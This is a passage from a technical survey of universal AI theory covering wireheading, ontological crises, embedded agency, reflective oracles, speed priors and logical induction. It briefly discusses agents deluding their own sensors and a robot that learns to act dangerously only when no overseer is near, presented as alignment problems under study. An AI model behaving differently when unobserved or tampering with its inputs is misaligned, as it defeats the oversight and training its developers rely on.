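Bill Hibbard's solution is to define utility on the agent's model of the environment. Such an agent has no reason to feed its camera false images, because its model predicts that the customer would still be hungry. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

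However accurate the agent's model is, the goal must also refer to something in it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one. Suppose a programmer defines a temperature goal in terms of the movement of atoms, and the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms. The agent now predicts better but can no longer judge whether the outcomes it predicts meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains.

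De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals between models with finitely many states. One map takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map does the reverse. With a good pair of maps, either model can simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc searches for the maps that minimise the total divergence between these predictions.

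In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor actually has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program mapped each end to the corresponding end and split the middle position of the new corridor almost equally between the two middle positions of the old one. The translated goal is still to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

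If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second position from the left, the same translation would make the new second position worth 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. This result is less obvious, and the old goal doesn't determine whether it is right. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models.

The problem is much worse for a universal agent, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. A program can predict the agent's observations perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to a corridor. Two programs can also make identical predictions from different hidden mechanisms, so experience can't decide between them even if the goal is satisfied in only one. AIXI avoids the difficulty because its goal is defined over percepts, which have the same format in every hypothesis, but this also makes it vulnerable to the delusion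 box. Nobody has a general method for specifying goals about the outside world that works for every program.

The difficulty comes partly from assuming that the agent first acquires a model and then needs a goal that fits it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) instead treats goals and representations as shaping each other. An agent that learns its model while pursuing a goal might keep the distinctions the goal requires, but it would still need a way to extend the goal to discoveries its designers never imagined.

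### Valuing whole histories

A less ambitious alternative to reward is to assign a utility to each complete history of actions and percepts. Because the history includes the agent's actions, the utility function could give a low value to any history in which the agent tampered with its sensors, provided someone can specify which actions count as tampering. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of these utility functions.

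They require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent that first presses a button at step $t$ receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$. Waiting until step 10 earns 0.9 and waiting until step 100 earns 0.99, so waiting longer is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

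Extending AIXI in this way also exposes a problem that hardly matters for prediction. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than one. A sum of rewards ends when the percepts stop, but a utility function over complete histories has no such default, so the designer has to decide what the missing probability means.

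One reading is that the history ends there, usually because the agent dies. The designer then has to assign utilities to finite histories as well. The other reading is that the program has failed as a predictor, so the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The mixture then stands for a set of probability distributions, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that evaluates each policy by the worst distribution in the set. The resulting expected value is a *Choquet integral*, which generalises the ordinary expectation to probabilities that aren't additive.

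The choice can reverse what the agent does. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the percepts at that step. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 has a value of exactly 1, while the value of always choosing action 2 depends on the reading.

| What the missing probability means | Value of always choosing action 2 | Better of the two policies |
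|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if every reward is 1 or 2 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if a reward of 0 is also possible | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Nothing, so the agent rescales the remaining probabilities | 2 | Action 2 |

The first and third rows agree because the worst outcome for a living agent is then a reward of 0 forever, which is as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove this in general for non-negative rewards that include 0. AIXI's usual value function therefore fits both readings, which may be why the ambiguity was easy to overlook. If rewards can be negative, the readings differ again, because an agent that expects only losses would rather have its history end.

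Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. That seems right, since a program can stop producing output when it gets stuck in a useless calculation, which has nothing to do with danger to the agent. The ignorance reading also has the technical advantage that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below. The death reading doesn't allow this in general. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance by itself doesn't justify assuming the worst. Unlike a predictor, an agent has to decide how to treat the missing probability before it can compare its actions.

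### Whether a goal is part of intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's score, the environment supplies the goal, but an agent's score still depends on what the agent wants. A version of AIXI changed only to minimise expected reward has the same prior, predicts just as well and searches just as far ahead, yet it gets the lowest possible score and so counts as less intelligent than an agent that does nothing.

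This result is acceptable under the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, the reversed agent is highly intelligent relative to its own goal, and the score measures something closer to its usefulness to whoever sets the rewards. Bowling and colleagues prefer to define goals separately from behaviour for a related reason. If a goal were just a policy, achieving it would only mean carrying out the policy, which would require little intelligence.

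A goal also doesn't have to be a permanent part of the agent. The agents that Richens and colleagues studied receive a new goal with each task and keep the ability to pursue whichever goal they are given. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines agents as systems that act to achieve goals, but points out that learning is also an optimisation problem, such as finding a function that predicts how a text continues. That objective selects the function during training, but the finished predictor doesn't necessarily try to bring anything about.

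A system could pass a broad test of cognitive skills without a lasting goal of its own, as long as someone else decides what to ask it. Once it has to choose its own experiments, it needs a way to rank their results. Even a knowledge-seeking agent ranks them, with curiosity as its utility function. Universal induction can't supply that ranking, because it gives the same predictions to an agent that wants patients cured and to one that wants them ill.

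## Modelling oneself and other agents as part of the world

An agent can pursue a goal only while the hardware that runs it keeps working, but AIXI's definition includes no hardware. The agent and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change how they think. An agent separated from its environment in this way is called *Cartesian*, after René Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Any agent that people could build would instead be an *embedded agent*, which is part of the world it models, so other things in the world can read, alter or destroy it.

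### Anvils and radiation

One of the two points in the embeddedness objection to AIXI is that its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and never predict them. No hypothesis can therefore represent the possibility that radiation will make the agent choose badly.

AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any environment containing a second AIXI. A computer can at least approximate each hypothesis from below, but AIXI is not computable even in that weak sense. Limiting the agent's resources doesn't solve this, because Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain size and is itself bigger than that.

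*The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue by Rob Bensinger, presents his and Yudkowsky's objection. In its main example, a robot running AIXItl can drop an anvil on its own head. The robot could learn to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its memory chips, but it would still assume that its later actions will come from intact memories. Depending on its experience, it might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil lands, or to see better with the camera lens out of the way.

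A defender of AIXI in the dialogue suggests punishing the robot whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger replies that this teaches the robot what its trainers consider dangerous, which may differ from what is actually dangerous. The robot may also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, which would give it a reason to test the anvil when nobody is around.

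The defender also suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent death. Universal mixtures already contain programs that stop producing output, so the dispute is about how much weight they get. Suppose a 1,000-bit program explains everything the robot has seen and keeps printing percepts forever, and adding a rule to stop when the anvil lands would take another 40 bits. The longer program starts with about a trillionth of the shorter one's weight. Both predict every percept before the impact equally well, so this ratio never changes while the robot is alive.

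This argument assumes that predicting death requires an extra rule, which may be false. The best explanation of a long, detailed history might be a simulation of physics plus a pointer to the wire that carries the camera's signal. If an anvil crushes the camera in that simulation, the wire goes dead, so the program needs no extra bits to predict a blank signal and no further reward. Bensinger's character concedes that universal induction sometimes predicts an endless null signal, but thinks this is very unlikely after a complicated history, a claim the dialogue doesn't prove.

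Damage that leaves the robot running is a harder problem for AIXI. Even a perfect simulation of physics would not keep Wyeth's robot out of the irradiated rooms, because the simulation cannot represent a change in how the robot chooses its actions.

### Adding actions to the predicted sequence

A direct repair is to apply universal induction to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so that hypotheses predict both. Wyeth and Hutter call the repaired agent *joint AIXI*. They observe that people usually assumed without proof that this approach would fail, and cite a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor as an example. They set out to replace such assumptions with theorems.

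To evaluate an action $a$ after history $h$, joint AIXI looks at what the universal mixture predicts after the sequence $ha$. The weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ at that point is proportional to

$$w_\nu\, \nu(ha).$$

In joint AIXI, unlike in AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's own actions well.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in a trivial environment where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predicted probability of the correct percept doesn't converge to one, and the probability of the whole series of correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture avoids both failures because copying is one of its hypotheses, which guarantees the correct series at least a fixed positive probability.

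The probability that joint AIXI loses here goes to programs that stop producing output, not to a wrong percept. Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to one removes the problem. The mixture then learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Whether it also learns probabilistic environments is an open question.

The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, so the theorem shows that a guarantee fails but not that the agent would behave badly. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it may be that none of them describes its behaviour correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore had to consider the worst case.

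Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took a more radical approach in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent in their most extreme model is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment, so the machine can overwrite any part of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

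### Two agents that must predict each other

A Bayesian agent learns to predict its environment if the true environment has positive weight in its prior. Two AIXI agents that play against each other violate this *grain of truth* condition, because neither is among the other's hypotheses. They might still predict each other well, but the usual theorem doesn't guarantee it. They also can't each run the other's program before acting, because agent 1 would simulate agent 2 simulating agent 1 and so on, and neither would ever act.

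Some small sets of policies do satisfy the condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and a typical set of rewards is as follows.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cooperating | 2 | 0 |
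| Reward for defecting | 3 | 1 |

Each policy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Suppose an agent is sure that its opponent will first defect in round 10. If the agent's discount factor is above one half, its best reply is to defect first in round 9. This earns it 3 instead of 2 in that round, and it earns 1 per round afterwards either way. Defecting any earlier would sacrifice a profitable round of cooperation. This best reply is also in the set, and so is a best reply to any other beliefs about which policy in the set the opponent follows.

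If one adds "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the set no longer contains the best reply to this wider range of opponents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem, because the other agent then has to consider that policy too, and its best reply may change to another policy outside the set, and so on. To solve the problem, a set must already contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

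In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that if every player is Bayesian and has a grain of truth, play in an infinitely repeated game eventually comes close to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. A set that satisfied the condition would therefore be valuable, but until 2015 the only known ones were small, like the set above.

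### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

The solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. Programs, which may use random coin flips, can query the oracle about whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with a probability above a specified $p$. The program in the query may consult the same oracle.

The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above $p$ and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The oracle treats programs that run forever without output as if they did produce an answer, by dividing the missing probability consistently between the possible outputs.

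Allowing the oracle to randomise prevents contradictions. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. Suppose instead that the oracle answers "yes" with probability $s$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-s$. If $1-s$ were above one half, the rules would require $s=1$, which makes $1-s$ zero. If it were below one half, the rules would require $s=0$, which makes $1-s$ one. The only consistent value is $s = 1/2$, where the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle is allowed to randomise.

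The same reasoning applies to two agents that predict each other. In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match, and player 2 wins a point if they differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads.

- Heads is worth $q$ to player 1 and tails is worth $1-q$. Player 1 therefore asks the oracle whether $q$ is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is "yes".
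- Heads is worth $1-p$ to player 2 and tails is worth $p$. Player 2 therefore asks whether $1-p$ is above one half, and shows heads if the answer is "yes".

If $q$ were above one half, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, which makes $q$ zero. If $q$ were below one half, both choices would reverse, which makes $q$ one. So $q$ must be one half, and the same argument gives $p = 1/2$. Heads and tails are then equally good for both players, so whatever they show is a best reply. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, so neither player has to simulate the other or decide to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every computable game has a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are computable with a reflective oracle.

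No program can compute such an oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a program can approximate one. Their program works with finite tables of answers to the first $k$ questions, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, rejects any table that breaks the rules, and tries to extend the remaining tables to a larger $k$. The answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but the program's output never shows how close they are. AIXI may be harder to compute than a reflective oracle, so Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

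### Learning to play against unknown opponents

The players of matching pennies above knew each other's programs, but the oracle also helps players who have to learn what their opponents do. The construction starts with a list of all programs that can consult the oracle. Each program defines a complete policy, because the oracle fills in any missing probability, and the list includes every computable policy. A program with access to the oracle can compute a weighted mixture of all these policies and a best reply to that mixture. Ordinary calculation can't always determine which of two actions is better, because their values may be equal or extremely close, but one question to the oracle settles the choice. This best reply is therefore a program on the list, as the grain of truth condition requires.

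Earlier theorems had suggested that no large set could work. The economist John Nachbar proved that several attractive properties of such a set are incompatible. One of them, "purity", requires that for every randomised policy in the set there is a deterministic one whose actions the randomised policy always takes with more than some fixed probability. The set of policies that use a reflective oracle lacks this property. Wyeth and colleagues describe one such policy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on the list and then does the opposite, so every deterministic program differs from it at some step.

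Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. Suppose the payoffs in matching pennies shift by tiny random amounts. The two actions are then almost never exactly equally good, so a rational player almost never randomises. If neither player randomises, either they fail to predict each other or one of them misses a chance to exploit the other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, which rules out shifts by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle has enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the theorem, but the result then depends on the oracle supplying a very precise balance.

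The 2016 paper proved that Thompson sampling agents converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even if they don't know the game's rules or that other players exist. Bayes-optimal agents may not converge, because they can stop exploring too early. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, found that the paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supplied one for repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. In these games, Bayesian players who use the same oracle eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium without deliberate exploration.

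The assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify because many different reflective oracles exist, and they can give different answers where a game has several equilibria. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, each must pass on the left or the right. "Both left" and "both right" are each consistent, so one oracle may predict the first and another the second. If the drivers consult different oracles, both can predict confidently and still crash. Sharing an oracle therefore provides some of the coordination that one might have hoped the players would learn. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. An agent facing a computable opponent doesn't have this problem, because the set contains every computable policy whichever oracle the agent uses.

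### One mixture over whole universes

In these constructions, an agent's environment can contain other agents of the same kind but not the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a group at Google that includes Hutter, makes the agent part of its environment too. It builds on Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2019 description of embedded agency.

Each hypothesis is now a *universe* $\lambda$, which gives a probability for the agent's next action as well as for the next percept. The agent predicts with a single weighted mixture over universes,

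$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\, \lambda(h),$$

and updates the weights on both its percepts and its own actions. Unlike Self-AIXI, whose self-model is separate, such an agent can learn about other agents from its own behaviour. This is useful if the agents are alike, for example because they are copies of one base model or because they found similar solutions to the same problem.

The benefit for prediction follows from dominance. Suppose two agents follow the same policy, which has a prior weight of $2^{-10}$. If one agent treats the two policies as independent, it gives this universe a weight of $2^{-20}$, so the bound on its total log loss is 20 bits. If it instead assigns probability one half to the other agent being its copy, the weight is about $2^{-11}$ and the bound is 11 bits. For universes in which the two policies differ, the bound increases by one bit. These are only upper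 bounds, but the paper also proves that the agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well on average when universes are weighted by its own prior.

The paper proves that the universal prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent, because universes with similar agents have shorter descriptions. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes nearly 1,000 fewer bits than describing one with that agent and an unrelated agent of similar complexity. The paper argues that the hypothesis of identical agents should therefore get a large prior weight. But there are vastly more pairs of different agents than pairs of identical ones, so the saving doesn't determine the total weight of the identical pairs, which depends partly on the reference machine.

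These agents also need a grain of truth, since the true universe contains the agent and its entire decision procedure. The paper shows that a reflective oracle can provide this grain of truth. It also proves that an alternative to the oracle exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypotheses can consult.

### Cooperating with a copy

The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows how linked beliefs can change what an agent does. An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against what may be an exact copy of itself. Let $\alpha$ be its probability that the other player is a copy, and let $c$ be the probability that an unrelated player cooperates. If the agent treats its own action as evidence about the other player, the two actions are worth

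$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 2\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)c\big], \qquad V(\text{defect}) = 1 + 2(1-\alpha)c.$$

Cooperating is better by $2\alpha - 1$, so the agent cooperates if it thinks it is more likely than not to be facing a copy of itself. For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

The agents don't need to know at the start that they are identical. The paper studies two such agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of a later reward. Suppose each begins with $\alpha = 0.1$ and puts half of its prior weight over policies on those that defect in round 1, a quarter on those that defect in rounds 1 and 2 if the opponent does too, and so on for the first four rounds. Both agents defect at first, but each round of identical behaviour is evidence that they are copies. The probability they give to being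 copies rises from 0.1 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and then 0.64, so both cooperate from round 5 onwards. If the prior gives too little weight to copies compared with policies that always defect, the agents defect forever.

The paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for such behaviour. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best reply given its own beliefs, which may link its action to the other agents' actions, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on how another agent would act if one of them deviated. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria in repeated games, and to approximate embedded equilibria if they all use the same mixture. The proofs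 also require every agent to give some probability to every possible action.

### Whether one's own choice is evidence

These agents follow *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action one would most like to learn one had taken. *Causal decision theory*, which the philosopher David Lewis and others defended, recommends the action with the best effects. Its defenders can accept that the twins' choices match but deny that this is a reason to cooperate. One twin's choice doesn't affect the other's, so the probability $x$ that the other cooperates is the same for both actions. Cooperating is worth $2x$ and defecting $1+2x$, so defecting is better by 1 whatever $x$ is.

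The dispute is about an action that the twin agents never take. Once both always cooperate, they predict what actually happens perfectly. But each also believes that if it defected, the other would too, and nothing in their experience tests this belief. A causal theorist can point out that if a fault made one twin defect by accident, the other would still cooperate. An evidential theorist can reply that an accident isn't a choice, and that anything that led one twin to *choose* defection would have led the other to choose it too. Better prediction can't settle this, because both sides can accept the same probabilities for everything that happens.

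Treating one's own action as evidence also caused the self-delusion in the prize-or-frog example. The expert's choice was correlated with the prize, whereas the model's was not. But an agent's choices are correlated with those of an exact copy. If a mixture over universes has a grain of truth, its predictions about actions the agent actually takes become accurate, so a delusion about those actions can't last.

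*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* chooses the evidential approach because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. Neither reason is a reply to the causal theorist's objection, since the first relies on the result being desirable and the second on convenience. The paper also cites philosophers who defend evidential reasoning directly.

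Cooperation alone doesn't prove that an agent sees itself as part of the world. The paper shows that an ordinary agent, with no model of itself, can also learn to cooperate if its prior gives enough weight to an environment that copies its current move. This agent behaves the same way as an embedded one, but it falsely believes that its choice causes the other player's. The paper defends the embedded account mainly by arguing that two identical agents are a more natural hypothesis than a copying environment.

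### What embedded agents still leave out

The equilibrium results are much less informative when agents have to learn what rewards their actions bring. The paper proves that in this general setting, *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Those beliefs can be as dogmatic as the priors that trap AIXI, so an agent that models itself still needs a suitable prior and exploration.

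It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use its knowledge of itself. The paper's ideal agent predicts its own actions, but when it plans, it ignores those predictions and assumes that it will carry out whatever plan it chooses. Suppose Wyeth's robot earns 10 for cleaning an irradiated room properly, loses 20 if it malfunctions there, and earns 2 for staying outside. It has learned that it malfunctions in such rooms 70 per cent of the time. If it plans as though it will act properly, it values entering at 10 and goes in. If it uses its self-model to predict its later actions, it values entering at $0.3 \times 10 - 0.7 \times 20 = -11$ and stays outside.

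The paper also describes agents of this more cautious kind, which plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model for later steps. The proof that such agents approach optimal planning needs the same condition on behaviour after unusual actions that Catt and colleagues assumed for Self-AIXI, but the paper shows that this condition fails for universal mixtures. One way around the problem is to let the agent plan further ahead over time, though this brings back much of the search that self-prediction was meant to avoid.

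All these agents have unlimited computation, even those that a program can approximate. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that already computes everything instantly has no reason to seek a faster processor, even though one could help a real robot a great deal.

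## Reasoning with limited computation

Hutter uses RSA, a common encryption method, to show how little computing time matters to AIXI. The public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can read the message. The instructions for finding the primes and then decrypting are short, so AIXI needs to learn only a few bits before it can read everything. A real computer can store the same instructions, but finding the primes would take far too long.

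Hutter counts this separation of data efficiency from computing time among the key insights that made an elegant theory of AI possible. It also leaves the theory with no account of what an agent should do when it can't finish a calculation. This omission is serious if much of intelligence consists of coping with limits on computation, but not if those limits only make intelligence harder to achieve.

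### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to consider only environment programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps, and then search their futures as before. Hutter considers the resulting agent practically useless because its guarantee covers only agents that also search by brute force. A brute-force chess player, for example, plays very badly when limited to a reasonable amount of time.

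AIXItl searches through policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could win every time by outputting a huge number, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it has a proof that they never overestimate. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, go through every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates.
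2. Keep the programs with such a proof that are at most $l$ bits long.
3. At each step, run all of them for up to $t$ units of time, and count the estimate of any that haven't finished as zero.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate, receive the next percept and go back to the third instruction.

Hutter proves that the winning estimate is at least as high as that of any program within these limits. Each step takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$, after a setup time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$. If $l$ is 100 and each program runs for a microsecond, one step could take about 40 quadrillion years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The setup would take far longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

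The theorem compares the programs' estimates of reward, which may differ from their actual rewards. A program might choose excellent actions and still lose because it can't justify a high estimate in time, or because the proof that it never overestimates is too long. The programs also have to take over from one another in the middle of a plan, and Hutter notes that it is hard to continue another player's chess game.

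AIXItl shows that a computable agent can still have a very general guarantee. But its method is no more efficient than AIXI's. It applies the same time limit $t$ to every program and has no way to determine which programs are worth running.

### A prior that penalises slow explanations

Another approach is to account for computing time in the prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior* in 2002, and *The New AI* describes it as based on the fastest way of describing an object rather than the shortest. It requires that everything no program can compute within time $t$ have a total probability at most inversely proportional to $t$.

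Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simple formula:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum is over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$. Here $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits, and $t(p,x)$ is the time it takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time therefore halves a program's weight, just as an extra bit of length does. In Schmidhuber's original version, each program contributes $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$ up to a constant factor, so length counts double.

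Suppose a 100-bit program needs $2^{40}$ steps to reproduce the data and a 120-bit program needs only $2^{10}$. The universal prior gives the shorter program about a million times more weight. The variant gives the faster program 1,024 times more weight. The original speed prior still gives the shorter program about 1,024 times more weight, because it penalises 20 extra bits of length as heavily as 40 doublings of the running time, and the longer program saves only 30.

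Filan and colleagues proved that their variant predicts well whenever a program can estimate the source's probabilities in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. On such a deterministic sequence, the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with its length. They proved the same for Schmidhuber's version on deterministic sequences but did not settle the case of random sources. Both priors are computable, so Putnam's argument still shows that they fail on some computable sequences, but these theorems imply that none of those sequences can be computed in polynomial time.

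Penalising slow explanations doesn't make the predictor itself fast, however. A speed prior assumes that the world is quick to compute, but the predictor still has to find the quick explanation. The fastest known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant, and Filan and colleagues proved that neither is computable in polynomial time.

### An approximation that ran on a workstation

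Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) developed the first practical approximation of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They replaced AIXI's two parts, the universal mixture and the search over futures, with faster methods.

For prediction, they used context tree weighting, which the later Self-AIXI and AIQI experiments also used. Each hypothesis is a tree that predicts the next bit from the most recent ones, and the values of those bits determine how many it uses. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit was 1, but also use the bit before it if the last bit was 0. There are 26 such trees of depth up to three and 458,330 of depth up to five. The method computes an exact Bayesian mixture over all of them, with more weight on simpler trees, in time proportional to the depth. This made depths of up to 96 bits practical.

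The agent planned by sampling possible futures. Cheese Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese, has four actions and 16 observations, so there are about 280 trillion combinations over eight steps, even without counting the different rewards. Instead of considering them all, the agent simulated 500 futures with its own model, spending more of them on actions that had done well so far while still trying the others.

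The table gives the resources the agent needed to play nearly optimally. The last column shows its score with a cruder planner, which compared only the first action of each simulated future and chose the rest at random.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per step | Average reward | With cruder planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
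| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Better planning made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. There, the agent must listen for the tiger while sitting, stand up, and then open a door. A planner that acts at random after its first move rarely finds this sequence. Veness and colleagues suspect that in most of their games an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

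They also tried a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

This was progress for its time because one program learned all these games without being told their rules. But its range of hypotheses was far narrower than AIXI's. Veness and colleagues said that expecting the program to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic. It also needed five million steps to master a poker game with three cards.

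Limited computation also meant that the AIXI approximation needed an extra component. It looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so it couldn't account for most of the later benefit of an experiment. Its designers therefore had to add a rule that made it act at random some of the time, whereas AIXI's exploration comes from its planning.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent that can't finish every calculation will be unsure of some facts that follow from what it already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose output depends on the 87,653rd digit of π. Someone who knows the program but hasn't calculated the digit is uncertain about the output, even though they need no more observations of the world to work it out. The paper calls this *logical uncertainty*.

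Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about a digit that mathematics determines. If a statement $A$ implies a statement $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. If the digit is in fact 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The universal predictor avoids the problem because it runs every program, so any hypothesis that includes the instruction to print the digit already predicts the right one.

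Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for reasoners with less time. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share is worth \$1 if its statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. A slow theorem prover outputs new theorems each day. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders, using computing time that grows only polynomially with the number of days.

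Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover announces the theorem on day 10, the trader has never had more than \$5 at risk. After 1,000 days it is \$500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. A trader *exploits* a market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader of this kind can exploit the market, and a reasoner whose probabilities satisfy it is a *logical inductor*.

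Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose the prover will show that at least one of two statements is true, but never which. If shares in them cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for \$5, and together they are worth at least \$10. A market that offered such prices forever would fail the criterion. Prices must therefore eventually reflect the logical relationships between statements, even those whose truth remains unknown.

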